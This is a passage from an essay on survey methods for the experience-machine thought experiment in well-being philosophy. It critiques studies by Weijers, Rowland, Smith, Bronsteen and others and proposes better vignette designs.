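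Choosing for a stranger also weakens status quo bias, since the respondent's own life is not at stake. There may have been little bias left for Boris's history to remove, so the result does not show that status quo bias is unimportant.

Weijers also misreads p-values, an error that anyone reusing the paper's figures should avoid. He takes 0.015 to mean that we can be nearly 99% confident that a difference is not due to chance, and 0.457 to mean nearly 55% confidence. A p-value can't give this kind of confidence, because it is calculated on the assumption that only chance is at work. A value of 0.457 means that if the history made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up nearly half the time.

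### Changes that came together

Self adds hardship and unpredictability to the machine in Nozick's story, but it also changes much else. Nozick's reader floats in a tank, picks experiences from a library and comes out every two years. Weijers's respondent has visited the machine before, would stay in it permanently, and is told to think only of her own good. Together, these changes raised acceptance by 18 points. The whole rise could have come from dropping the two-yearly breaks, which some people had found depressing, rather than from adding grief.

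Comparing Weijers's other versions can't show whether mentioning felt autonomy and tough situations changes people's answers, because he used the same sentence about them in all of his own 2012 scenarios.

Adding hardship may also have large effects that cancel out. Some respondents who find constant bliss creepy may consider the machine only if it includes some grief, while others may lose interest because they have had enough grief already. If the two groups were the same size, the overall percentage would not change, and a researcher who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that nobody cared about hardship.

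The even starting point also gives respondents evidence about the machine. They learn that Boris has lived in it for half his life without coming to harm and that nearly all his best moments happened there. In the plain Stranger version, he has only been offered the machine. Any extra support for the machine could therefore come from his good experience of it, even if status quo bias played no part. A version in which Boris had spent half his life in each place and had enjoyed both equally would separate these explanations, provided the machine still offered him more pleasure in future.

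Choosing for a stranger is the cleanest of the three changes, but what it removes is open to interpretation. In his 2019 slides, Weijers acknowledges that people may be holding on to their relationships and their home, which would explain both his results and De Brigard's. A respondent has no relationship with Boris's friends, so she gives up nothing by sending him into the machine. That makes her less biased only if it is a bias to take one's own friends into account.

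None of the surveys that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews varied the hardship clause or the unpredictability clause alone. Some later vignettes come close. Rowland dropped the rollercoaster phrase, but he also made the two lives equally pleasant, so his result can't be attributed to the missing unpredictability. For his 2018 talk, Weijers kept both clauses and added that people in the machine have none of the health or disability problems of normal life. This removes one of the most common kinds of hardship but leaves grief and striving. He didn't also give a similar group the version with illness left in, which would have tested the effect of removing it.

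The closest thing to a test of hardship came about by accident, when Weijers reworded scenarios between 2011 and 2012. He first wrote that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions and faced tough situations", then changed this to say that it only felt that way. According to his notes, these scenarios did not otherwise differ between the two years.

| Version | 2011: real decisions and hardship | 2012: felt decisions and hardship |
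|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 48% chose the machine (45 of 93) | about 52% (reconstructed as 43 of 82) |
| No-status-quo | 60% (75 of 124) | 55% (42 of 77) |

Support for the machine fell slightly in one version and rose slightly in the other, with an average change of about one percentage point, give or take ten. The 2012 wording takes away something from the machine that many people say they care about, so we might expect support to drop in both versions. Perhaps these students didn't care about it, or they may have skimmed past half a sentence in the middle of a long vignette. The comparison is also between different students in different years, and it changes autonomy and hardship at once, so it can rule out a very large effect of the wording but not a moderate one.

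### Whether staged hardship is hardship

The changes to the scenario matter more philosophically than they seem to have mattered to the students. Suppose that Boris, in the machine, loses his mother. His grief is real and as painful as anyone's, but the mother was simulated and nobody has died.

A hedonist would count the pain of staged grief against the machine. On this view, the grief could improve Boris's life only by making later pleasures greater, which is how Mr Smith explained the unpleasant episodes in De Brigard's story. A hedonist designing the best possible machine would add hardship only where it increased pleasure overall. The hardship clause is therefore a concession to people who aren't hedonists, or who at least find unbroken pleasure hard to believe in, and it is unclear whether it gives them what they want.

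Adding hardship to the machine often doesn't make it more appealing. A woman who nurses her father through his last illness has a miserable year, but she may later count it among the most worthwhile things she has done, because he needed someone and she was there. The machine could give her the same year, down to the sleepless nights, but there would be no father who needed her. If she values the hardship because he needed her, a machine with grief in it is no better for her than one without, and she might well think it worse, since she would suffer without helping anyone.

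Striving is more complicated because it depends on who makes the decisions. Under the 2012 wording, a climber in the machine feels herself decide to turn back below the summit as a storm comes in, but that decision is part of the programme. Nozick wrote in 1974 that the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us", and he stressed that "live" is an active verb. If someone refused his machine for that reason, the clause about felt autonomy gives her no reason to change her mind, and the words "you didn't really do these things" confirm her suspicion.

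The 2011 wording describes something closer to a flight simulator. A pilot handling a simulated engine fire makes real decisions and can get them wrong. Nobody is in danger, but her composure is real and she may become a better pilot. Similarly, a climber in this kind of machine really chooses whether to turn back, so she shows real caution or recklessness even though the mountain doesn't exist. Nozick's charge that there would be no fact about whether a person in the tank is brave is therefore much weaker against this machine, although the person inside still can't rescue anybody.

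This makes the 2011 machine much more attractive on Nozick's terms, and therefore a worse test of hedonism. A respondent who accepts it may be giving up only part of her contact with reality, since she still makes her own decisions and they still show her character. The 2012 wording is the stricter test because that machine offers pleasure and the feeling of agency, but nothing else that Nozick thought people wanted.

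The phrase "tough situations" is therefore too vague for a new vignette. The vignette needs to state, in a sentence respondents will notice, whether the person in the machine can make real choices and whether she can fail. Describing the feeling of difficulty is enough to reassure people that the machine wouldn't be dull, but respondents who want to accomplish something difficult need to know whether they would really be doing so.

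## Making the two lives equally pleasant

Weijers told respondents that Boris's experiences would be vastly more enjoyable in the machine, and 55% chose the machine for him. Those who chose it were not necessarily hedonists. Some may have thought that contact with reality is good but that enough extra pleasure outweighs it, a view that Rowland calls Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism and thinks explains De Brigard's results.

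Suppose we score the happiness of a life from 0 to 10, and contact with reality is worth another *r* points to the person living it. Hedonism implies that *r* is zero. If the machine life is *g* points happier than the real one, a person who judges by these scores will choose the machine when *r* is less than *g* and reality when *r* is greater. When *g* is 5, choosing the machine shows only that *r* is below 5. Both a hedonist and someone who would give up four points of happiness to live in the real world would make that choice.

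In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (2018), Chad Stevenson argues that answers to machine scenarios in general are calculations about pay-offs and trade-offs, not intuitions about what is valuable. This would help explain why people disagree so much about the scenarios. To find out whether reality counts at all, a researcher can set *g* to zero, so that even a small value of *r* decides the answer.

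### Lives that feel the same

An equal-experience comparison is a choice between a real life and a machine life that are equally pleasant or feel exactly the same. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2003), a defence of hedonism, gives an early example. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave, kind and witty, chooses her own path and enjoys all of it. Q has been in an experience machine since birth, and it replays P's experiences to her, so their experiences are indistinguishable. Hedonism implies that the two women are equally well off, and Crisp concedes that most people will recoil from this.

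Lin uses a comparison of this kind to argue that hedonism is false. A and B have lives that feel identical, but B spends his in a machine. If hedonism were true, A would be no better off than B, but Lin holds that A is better off. Neither man moves from one life to another, so status quo bias can't affect the comparison, and the argument doesn't depend on what anyone would choose or desire.

A hedonist will deny that A is better off. Lin replies that this doesn't make the argument circular, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must reject at least one of its premises. But people still need a reason to believe the premise, and Lin appeals to their intuition about the two lives. Weijers and Nicholls say it is reasonable to believe that A is better off if the vast majority of reasonable people have this intuition and nothing in the story biases them. Researchers can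 use a survey to check both conditions.

Shelly Kagan had already described a similar pair of lives that didn't involve a machine. A businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his partner was embezzling. Another businessman has the same experiences, but his beliefs are true. Most people think the second man had the better life.

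Kagan's story of the deceived businessman avoids worries about machines breaking down but raises others. Readers know how much it hurts to discover a betrayal, and may find it hard to believe that he never suspected anything. They may also be angry with the people who used him. His family deceive him for their own benefit, whereas Nozick's trustworthy aliens are trying to help the people they deceive.

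Crisp also reverses the comparison by imagining R, who has P's novel, discoveries and virtues but takes no pleasure in any of them. Crisp doubts that this life has any value for R, and suggests that achievements seem good for people because people usually enjoy them. But this would not show that achievement adds nothing to P's life, because someone could think that an achievement benefits a person only if she enjoys it and still think that P is better off than Q.

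### Rowland's survey

Rowland tested an equal-experience comparison on 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The vignette was again about Boris, with the following changes.

| Detail | Weijers's wording | Rowland's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Boris's past | Nearly all his best experiences in the machine, nearly all his worst in reality | Half his best experiences in each; no mention of the worst |
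| Boris's future | Machine experiences vastly more enjoyable and varied | Equally happy either way, and Boris knows this |
| What the respondent remembers | An unpredictable rollercoaster ride of remarkable experiences | Machines are extraordinarily safe and can provide remarkable experiences |
| How the machine felt | As if you made decisions and faced tough situations | The same, and your life, plans, relationships and achievements felt real |
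| Reliability | Assume that machines always work perfectly | The same, plus an assurance that the machine won't malfunction or break while Boris is in it |
| Making the choice | Boris must decide between the two lives | Boris must actively choose one of two new lives, or he will not go on living |

The added assurances are for people who would refuse the machine because they don't trust it. The warning that Boris will otherwise die prevents respondents from treating either life as the default. Rowland kept Weijers's question about what would be best for Boris himself and the instruction to ignore effects on other people.

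Of the 81 respondents, 73 (90%) chose the real life (95% confidence interval about 82% to 95%). Only 45% of Weijers's students had chosen reality for Boris. Removing the machine's advantage in pleasure probably explains most of this difference, but Rowland didn't give Weijers's version to a similar online group, so the other changes, or differences between online workers and first-year students, may also have contributed.

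Rowland also read the explanations of the eight people who chose the machine. Seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant, so only one accepted the story and still preferred the machine. Rowland doesn't report checking the explanations of the 73 who chose reality in the same way. In Weijers's test of Nozick's story, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that conflicted with what they had been told. If the same share of Rowland's 73 did so, about 48 would remain, against one for the machine. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on respondents who misunderstood the story.

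Rowland made the two lives equally happy, whereas Crisp and Lin imagine lives that feel exactly the same. Boris might spend his real life as a baker and his machine life as an astronaut, and be equally happy in both. Someone who thinks only experiences matter, but that some have value beyond the pleasure they give, could prefer one life for the experiences in it. Rowland's survey therefore tests hedonism better than it tests the broader view that well-being consists only of mental states.

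### The missing third option

A convinced hedonist should think it makes no difference which life Boris chooses, but Rowland did not give participants that option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a mistake that severely undermines the study.

Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, and that most of them explained that reality matters in itself. Rowland also expects indifferent people to choose each option about equally often, so if many people had been indifferent, the machine would have received many votes too.

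If all eight votes for the machine came from indifferent people, the coin-flip argument implies that roughly eight more indifferent people chose reality, for a total of 16 out of 81 (20%). Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be as high as 37%. If only one vote for the machine was genuine, the estimate falls to about 3%, with an upper limit of roughly 15%.

This calculation fails if indifferent people don't choose at random. A respondent who thinks the two lives are equally good must still pick one, and "the real life" sounds like the more respectable answer. If every indifferent person chose the real life, they would add no votes for the machine, however many of them there were. The written explanations are better evidence, but Rowland didn't ask anyone whether the lives were equally good, and people tend to defend a choice they have just made and may not mention that they nearly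 made the other one.

The obvious remedy is to add a "both lives are equally good for him" option. Stevenson objects that Weijers and De Brigard also gave people only two options, so respondents couldn't say that they didn't know or how certain they were. "Equally good" and "I don't know" need to be separate options, because a confident hedonist would choose the first and a puzzled respondent would choose the second.

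### The freebie problem

Even if nobody is indifferent between the two lives, it is hard to tell how much people value reality when they can choose it without giving up any pleasure. Weijers and Nicholls call this the freebie problem. In their example, both lives score 7 out of 10 for experience, but one scores 9 for reality and the other scores 1. Anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that reality is good for people should choose the life with more of it, since the experiences are equally good.

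A respondent might be 95% sure that hedonism is true. She thinks there is a 5% chance that reality matters, and that if it does, it is worth 4 points on the happiness scale. For her, the expected advantage of the real life is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 points. Because the lives are otherwise equal, even this small advantage leads her to pick the real one. Someone who is certain that reality is worth 4 points gives the same answer. A survey of people like the first respondent could therefore find 100% support for reality, even though all of them were nearly sure that hedonism was true.

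Complete certainty about hedonism would be hard to justify. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, cite a survey in which only 13% of professional philosophers accepted it. Weijers and Nicholls point out that the problem affects other theories too. Suppose someone believes that getting what you want is the only thing that makes your life go well. If she is offered a happy life and a miserable one that satisfy her wants equally, she should still take the happy one in case her theory is wrong. In *The freebie problem* (2018), Weijers argues that every thought experiment with this structure has the same flaw, including Kagan's story of the businessman.

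The objection is strong against a survey that asks what Boris should choose, as Rowland's did, but weaker against Lin, whose argument is about which life *is* better. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a 5% chance of rain doesn't believe it will rain. Similarly, a 95% convinced hedonist may choose the real life to be safe and still say that the two lives are probably equally good. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life and intuitively valuing it more highly are effectively equivalent in most cases. That may be true of quick reactions, but a researcher can separate choosing from valuing by asking participants to judge which life is better and allowing "equally good" as an answer.

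Hedging also probably explains few of the responses to Rowland's survey. Most respondents wrote that reality matters in itself, whereas someone who was hedging might have written that Boris had nothing to lose. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that most respondents think reality has some value for Boris, but it doesn't show how much.

### Putting a price on reality

To find out how much people value reality, a researcher has to make them give up some happiness to choose it. Suppose Boris's real life would score 5 for happiness, and separate groups read that his machine life would score 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. The table gives invented results for two towns, Ashby and Milford.

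| How much happier the machine life is | Ashby: chose reality | Milford: chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Equally happy | 90% | 90% |
| 1 point | 85% | 25% |
| 2 points | 70% | 10% |
| 3 points | 55% | 5% |
| 4 points | 40% | 5% |

The equal-experience comparison alone would not show the difference between the two towns. Most people in Milford switch to the machine when it offers one more point of happiness than reality, while most people in Ashby still choose reality when the machine offers three more. If we draw straight lines between the results, Ashby would split evenly when the machine offers about 3.3 extra points, and Milford would split evenly at about 0.6.

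The one-point gap also solves most of the freebie problem. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism would be giving up one point of happiness for a 5% chance that reality matters apart from happiness. To justify that, reality would have to be worth at least 20 points, twice the length of the whole scale. People who still choose reality must therefore see more than a slight chance that it matters in this way, unless they have misunderstood the story or are answering a different question.

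The gap in pleasantness at which people switch lives depends on both how much they think reality is worth and how sure they are that it is worth anything. Someone who is certain that reality is worth 3 points will switch at the same gap as someone who thinks it is equally likely to be worth 6 points or nothing. If researchers need to distinguish the two, they can ask people how confident they are that reality is worth anything.

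Existing surveys give only a rough idea of how much happiness people would give up to live in reality. Even if Rowland's and Weijers's groups were comparable, nobody knows how many points of happiness a "vastly" more enjoyable life is worth. A new survey could describe the gap more concretely, for instance as two extra hours of enjoyment a day. It would need about 160 people for each size of gap to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 55%. Another group could read that the *real* life was happier by one point. Hedonists and their critics should all choose reality there, so the number who chose the machine would suggest how many people had misread the question.

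Weijers and Nicholls, whose rating question also trades pleasure against reality, propose that it is reasonable to reject hedonism unless the vast majority of acceptable responses favour the happier machine life. By that standard, the nearly even split over Boris would count against hedonism, although Weijers had concluded that it wasn't strong evidence either way. The standard makes sense if respondents have set aside everything except Boris's own good, because hedonism then predicts that nearly all of them will choose the machine. In an ordinary sample, though, some of the votes for reality will come from people who also considered other things.

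### Moral judgements about the real life

Moral approval of the person in the real world could affect people's answers regardless of any difference in pleasure between the two lives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise this objection to equal-experience comparisons. The person in the real world contributes something to it and the person in the machine does not, so people who say the real-world life was better for the person living it may be admiring a morally better life. Crisp's example is especially vulnerable to this objection, because P's discoveries presumably help other people while Q's help nobody.

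Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron tested how far moral judgements affect people's answers to different questions about a life. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, they gave 283 people descriptions of two equally contented characters, one of whom behaved much worse. In one pair, a plantation owner in the American South kept slaves in cruel conditions, while a doctor in the same region cured the sick. Both men were cheerful, slept well and enjoyed their families. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each man was happy, was doing well and led a good life.

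Across all the pairs, bad conduct lowered ratings of "leads a good life" by about one standard deviation, a large effect. It lowered ratings of "is doing well" by 0.43 standard deviations and "is happy" by 0.36. About a quarter of respondents produced these smaller effects, while most gave both characters the same rating. Many people can evidently keep moral judgements out of their answers if the question makes it easy. A survey on hedonism should therefore ask how well things went *for* the person rather than who had "the good life".

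This doesn't rule out de Lazari-Radek and Singer's explanation, because slavery differs from a harmless life in a tank. A direct test would compare two lives that do equally little for anyone else. For example, a solitary amateur astronomer could spend forty years mapping the stars and leave no record, while another man has the same experiences in a machine. If people still rate the astronomer's life as better for him, his contribution to the world can't be the reason.

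### Changing the facts while holding feelings fixed

Other researchers have studied the same issue without experience machines, by changing the facts of a person's life but not the person's feelings. Kneer and Haybron did this in 2019 with a story much like Kagan's. According to Bronsteen and colleagues, respondents read about a man who felt cheerful and satisfied and rated how his life was going. They then learned that his family and friends despised him, and rated it again. His feelings influenced the ratings much more than the facts he didn't know about did. But the deception affected answers about whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than answers about whether he was happy.

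Kneer and Haybron also combined good and bad circumstances with good and bad feelings. Feelings again mattered far more, though circumstances had a "sizeable" effect. An earlier study by Haybron, described in the blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, gave a starker result, with people saying that a deluded man was happy but did not have well-being. The contrast suggests that results depend a good deal on whether the researcher asks a yes-or-no question about well-being or asks for a rating of how someone is doing.

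Bronsteen and colleagues ran a larger study with 1,253 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person read one story about Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer, and rated from 1 to 7 how well his life went for him. Some stories differed in how happy he was, some in how successful he was, and some in whether he had the career he wanted.

| What varied | Low | Neutral | High | High minus low |
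|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 | 2.82 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 | 1.30 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 | 0.96 |

In the stories that varied success, Richard was very happy throughout and didn't care about recognition. Success still raised the average rating by 1.3 points (95% interval about 1.05 to 1.55), whereas a hedonist would expect it to make no difference.

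The freebie problem barely affects this result. Each respondent saw only one version of Richard, so nobody could choose success as a free extra to break a tie. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that success matters would have rated Richard only slightly higher for succeeding. The size of the difference in ratings therefore indicates how much weight respondents gave to success, which Rowland's 90% does not.

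Some respondents may have assumed that a famous Richard was happier than an obscure one, despite what they read. The unsuccessful painter also has to support himself by other means, which sounds like a harder life. The comparison between average and great success avoids this detail and still shows a difference of 0.77 points.

The study is also relevant to Crisp's pleasureless life. When Richard was highly successful but went through life without feeling strongly either way, people gave him an average of 5.77 out of 7, slightly more than they gave the happy but unsuccessful Richard. Crisp would presumably have expected a much lower score. However, the scale has no point that means "of no value to him", and a man without strong feelings may still have enjoyed himself a little.

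In a second study, Bronsteen and colleagues gave 1,128 people stories about characters who were either happy but unsuccessful or successful but unhappy. Jenny, for example, was either a happy ballet teacher in a small town or an unhappy star in Paris. People who read about the happy characters gave an average rating of 5.02, against 3.89 for the successful ones. Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Jenny's happiness as a teacher was as great as her success as a star. Without a common scale, we can't work out from the ratings how much happiness people would give up for success. Weijers's "vastly more enjoyable" machine has the same difficulty.

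These findings count against the idea that ordinary people care only about how a life feels, but success is different from contact with reality. The unsuccessful Richard really paints his pictures and knows that few people admire them. Kneer and Haybron's deceived man is closer to someone in an experience machine because his happiness rests on false beliefs. But he has also lost his family's love, and people who rate his life lower may care more about that than about the deception.

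## Separating lost relationships from lost reality

Entering Nozick's machine means giving up the people you know along with the rest of the real world, and leaving De Brigard's means giving up everyone you thought you knew. People might therefore refuse to enter the first or leave the second because they don't want to lose their family and friends.

Basil Smith suggested in 2011, as an alternative to status quo bias, that people are holding on to particular things worth having. On his account, it can be quite rational to turn down a more pleasant life to keep them. In his 2019 slides, Weijers describes Smith's view as an appeal to "specific losses", chiefly of people and places.

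The suggestion would explain why De Brigard's students found Monaco no more attractive than an undescribed life. They would know nobody in Monaco, whereas students who read no description could suppose that their own family was waiting outside the machine. However, the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

Smith also ran his own surveys. In one version, people who left the machine had to start again among strangers. In another, their friends and surroundings would be recreated in reality, so they would not feel any loss. In *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, Smith (2012) mentions nine such tests in three countries and says he got "the opposite results" to De Brigard. He can't mean all nine, because 71% stayed in the machine when leaving meant starting again. Presumably most people left in the second version. That would support his explanation, but Weijers objects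 that this version has the freebie problem, since respondents could choose reality without giving anything up. Smith didn't want readers to rely on these results, because he doubts that surveys can test the machine.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers accepts that lost relationships may make status quo bias look much stronger in De Brigard's results than it is. He still thinks a non-negligible bias would remain.

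Kawall had made a similar point in 1999 using a choice without a machine. You could have a happier and more productive life in the real world, which would also make other people happier, but you could never see your home, family or friends again. Kawall thinks most people would refuse, and infers that the machine itself has little to do with their refusal of Nozick's offer. This goes too far, because people could refuse the real life to keep their relationships, but refuse the machine both for that reason and because its experiences aren't real. A survey could use a similar choice as a control, with one group reading about the machine and another about an equally happy real life on the far side of the world with no way back. If 80% refused the machine and 75% refused to emigrate, there would be little sign that the machine's unreality put people off.

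### Why "ignore your family" may not work

Weijers's question tells respondents to ignore the effects on their family, friends and other dependents. This covers the harm respondents might do by leaving, but not what they themselves would lose. A man whose brother would manage well without him can follow the instruction and still refuse the machine because he wants to go on knowing his brother. Smith had this kind of reason in mind.

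The instruction may not remove the sense of duty either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of Weijers's respondents, who refused Nozick's machine with the words "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". It also quotes a philosopher in a 2018 study by Löhr who wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son". "Cannot" could mean that the philosopher tried to leave them out and failed, or that it would be wrong to try. Either way, the answer isn't only about the respondent's own good.

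Hewitt (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, proposes giving the story concrete details that would make a consideration irrelevant, because our intuitions don't always respond when someone merely stipulates that it is. Hewitt is discussing practical reasons to do with pleasure and pain, but the advice works for duties too. Nozick went part of the way when he wrote that other people *can* plug in as well, though a reader may still picture a son who decides not to.

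### Weijers's 2018 experiments

Weijers followed something like this advice in two vignettes presented at a conference in October 2018. In both, it is 2062 and the respondent is offered a permanent place in an experience machine. She remembers a visit much like the one in his earlier vignettes, but with no illness or disability. Each machine serves one person, so she would meet no real people inside, only enhanced versions of her favourite people and "amazing new people". If she refuses, she will never get another offer.

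The second vignette adds that all her family, friends and dependents have already accepted places in their own machines. She will have no further contact with them whether or not she connects, but if she does, she will experience being with enhanced versions of them.

In both vignettes, respondents are asked what would be best for them, ignoring effects on other people. Weijers recruited Americans with at least a high-school education through Mechanical Turk and used attention tests and completion times to check that they read carefully.

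| | One-person machine | Family and friends already in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Company if she stays | Her own family and friends, by implication | None of the people she knows |
| Company if she connects | Simulated versions of them | Simulated versions of them |
| "You should accept" | 42% of 140 | 68% of 101 |
| 95% confidence interval | 34% to 50% | 59% to 77% |

The difference is 26 percentage points, with an interval of about 14 to 38. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 10,000 studies.

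Weijers presented the same figures again in 2019 but doesn't seem to have published them in a paper since. His list of publications already includes a chapter dated 2027 but nothing that reports these experiments. The slides therefore remain the main record, and they leave out some details that a journal would normally require. For example, Weijers doesn't report assigning people to the two vignettes at random, and he calls the second one "survey 2", so he may have run them at different times with somewhat different people.

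### What the 26 points can be credited to

If the two groups were comparable, the added paragraph made more people accept the machine. But it changed several things at once. The respondent can no longer keep her relationships by staying, which is the change Weijers wanted to test. She also has nobody left to look after, and her familiar life is over whatever she does, so status quo bias is less likely to make her stay. And everyone she trusts has chosen a machine, which she may take as a recommendation.

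Her real life has probably become less happy as well. Suppose she thinks contact with reality is worth 4 points on the happiness scale. If the machine life is 3 points happier than her real one, she refuses it. If losing her family then makes her real life 2 points less happy, the machine life is 5 points happier and she accepts. Her answer has changed even though she values her relationships only for the happiness they bring.

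In *Simulating Pleasure*, an article for Daily Philosophy, Weijers, Nick Munn and Lorenzo Buscicchi describe a case that would remove one of these explanations. Your friends and family have all died in an accident, and a machine would let you continue your relationships with simulated versions of them. In this case, your friends and family haven't chosen the machine themselves, so they haven't implicitly recommended it. A survey could compare this story with the 2018 one to see how much the recommendation matters, although grief over the accident could also affect people's answers.

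Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share who stayed fell from 58% to 32%. But the fall in this share doesn't show how much less people valued reality. If many respondents were close to undecided, a small loss of value could have changed all their answers.

The 26 points may also include people who care about reality. The one-person machine would make a respondent feel that she was still with her sister. If she refuses because the woman in the machine wouldn't really be her sister, she disagrees with hedonism as much as someone who refuses because the mountains wouldn't be real. But if she refuses because her sister needs her, her answer has no bearing on hedonism. The percentages don't show how many people refused for each reason.

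The 68% who accepted may still think real company is better than simulated company, since they couldn't have the people they loved in either case. To find out whether they cared about having the real people, a researcher could offer a shared machine where respondents would meet their actual families, who are also connected to it. If many more people accepted this than accepted a private machine with equally pleasant copies, this would show that they value real relationships even in artificial surroundings.

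The 32% who stayed are just as hard to interpret. In 2019, Weijers asked how many of them cared about reality as such and how many cared about real relationships, which could include new ones, or about real places. He described two other cases but didn't survey anyone on them. In one, a person must enter a machine and can take copies of either the people or the places she likes. In the other, every other human is gone, and she can stay in her real surroundings or continue her relationships in a machine. Weijers expects people to choose company both times, and concludes that people matter more than reality. The second case is supposed to offer equal pleasure either way, but it is hard to imagine being the last person on Earth without imagining being lonely.

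### Why 42% is not a rise from 16%

Weijers calls his one-person vignette "basically a clean version of Nozick's original". Its acceptance rate was 26 points higher than the 16% he found for the original in an earlier survey. But the earlier respondents were first-year students in New Zealand reading Nozick's 1974 text, and the later ones were American online workers reading about a redesigned machine. The difference therefore doesn't show that cleaning up the story raised acceptance, or that people became more willing to use such a machine between the surveys.

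Weijers's Self vignette, which about 34% of the students seem to have accepted, is a closer comparison. The gap between 34% and 42% is small enough to be chance, and it could also reflect the different populations and the new promise of a life without illness.

### Who accepted the machine

Weijers also looked for differences between people who accepted the machine and people who refused. He measured personality, well-being, health, religion, politics, familiarity with technology and much else, then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an answer change with each measure. He warned on a slide that he hadn't corrected for the number of variables and called the exercise "fishing". The results for the one-person machine are therefore hypotheses for a future study to test.

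| A one-point rise in | Change in the odds of refusing | p |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in virtual reality | 37% lower | 0.005 |
| Closed-mindedness | 38% lower | 0.023 |
| Time spent feeling depressed in the past week | 42% lower | 0.017 |
| Flourishing (separate analysis) | 36% higher | 0.045 |

The odds of refusing are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting. For someone with a 58% chance of refusing, a one-point increase in interest in virtual reality would lower that chance to about 47%.

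If a researcher tests 20 measures that have no real effect, on average one will have a p-value below 0.05. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 tests. None of the results in the table would meet that standard.

The finding about depression is at least plausible, since people whose real lives feel bad have more to gain from the machine. Most theories of well-being would predict it, so it wouldn't help decide between them. The finding about flourishing, which Weijers measured by asking about things such as purpose, optimism and supportive relationships, fits the same explanation.

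One result fits poorly with Smith's account. When Weijers analysed the flourishing questions separately, people with more supportive relationships were *less* likely to refuse the one-person machine (p = 0.036), even though they had more to lose. But the questions overlap a good deal, so the estimate for any one of them is unstable.

In the second vignette, where family and friends had gone, people with supportive relationships were again more likely to accept the machine. This makes more sense here, because they would have the most to regain. Depression and interest in virtual reality were no longer significant predictors, and Weijers suggests that once people think about losing their relationships, nothing else seems to matter. But the second group was smaller, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the two virtual reality estimates about one time in five.

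### What the vignette has to settle

How much contact with reality someone loses in an experience machine depends on the details of the scenario. They might share the machine with their friends, know that it is a machine and understand how it works, or they might be alone and wrong about nearly everything. If the researcher doesn't specify these details, respondents will make their own assumptions.

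| Question | What Weijers told respondents in 2018 | What they could still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Are other conscious people inside? | No real people, but enhanced and "amazing new" ones | The simulated people have feelings, so they could be real friends |
| How wrong is the person about the machine world? | Nothing | That world is consistent and she understands it, or the program keeps deceiving her |
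| How wrong is she about the real world? | She has no idea that she is in a machine | She believes her family is with her, or that they moved away long ago |
| What is life outside like? | Less enjoyable, with illness; in the second vignette, without the people she knows | She will make new friends, or everyone else has gone too |

A detailed enough simulation of a person might be conscious, and respondents who think so could accept the machine without giving up real company. In a reversed scenario, where respondents are told they are already in a machine and asked whether to leave, the same belief gives them a reason to stay, because leaving would mean abandoning people who love them. A researcher who wants the machine to offer no real company has to tell respondents that the simulated people have no thoughts or feelings.

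Being wrong about the machine world is different from being wrong about the real one. A woman in a machine might keep a record of the birds in her garden. If the simulation is consistent, her counts are accurate for the simulated garden, and her mistake is thinking the garden is real. If the program changes the birds whenever she looks away and alters her notes to match, she doesn't understand even the simulated garden. Both lives might feel the same to her, but someone who cares about knowledge could accept the first and refuse the second.

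De Brigard's prison scenario shows how much the life outside the machine can affect people's answers. Leaving that life undescribed isn't neutral either, because a respondent who learns that a machine designed her ordinary life to please her may infer that reality must be worse.

### Writing the relationship clause

The clause should state what happens to the respondent's family and friends under each option, how they will fare, and whom she will really meet. A survey could give one group this text:

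> Your family and friends live near you and are happy. They will be just as happy whatever you choose. If you stay, you will go on seeing them. If you connect, you will never meet them again, although it will seem to you that you do. The people in the machine are images with no thoughts or feelings. Your life will be fairly happy if you stay and very happy if you connect.

A second group would read that their family and friends are moving to a distant settlement, where they will be happy but out of contact. The text would add that a respondent who stays will make new friends. Everything else, including the happiness of each life, would be the same as in the first group's text. Nobody in this story has chosen a machine, so respondents can't take the move as a recommendation. The researcher should assign people to the two texts at random. Afterwards, the researcher should ask how happy they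 imagined each life to be, since some won't believe that they could lose everyone and still be fairly happy.

Few people will believe the first text when it says that nobody would miss them, and this weakness is hard to remove. Respondents' written explanations can show how often this or another part of the clause has failed. The examples here are invented.

| Explanation | How to read it |
|---|---|
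| "My children need me." | She is still answering out of duty |
| "I'd miss my friends too much." | She hasn't accepted that she would seem to be with them |
| "It wouldn't really be my sister." | She has understood the story and values the real relationship |
| "I'd be lonely out there." | She hasn't accepted that she would make friends and be fairly happy |

The researcher should classify the explanations of both those who accepted the machine and those who refused, preferably without knowing which text each person read. If 20% of the people who read one text refused out of duty and only 2% of those who read the other did, duty could account for up to 18 points of the difference in refusal rates.

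## Changing the device, the duration and who is affected

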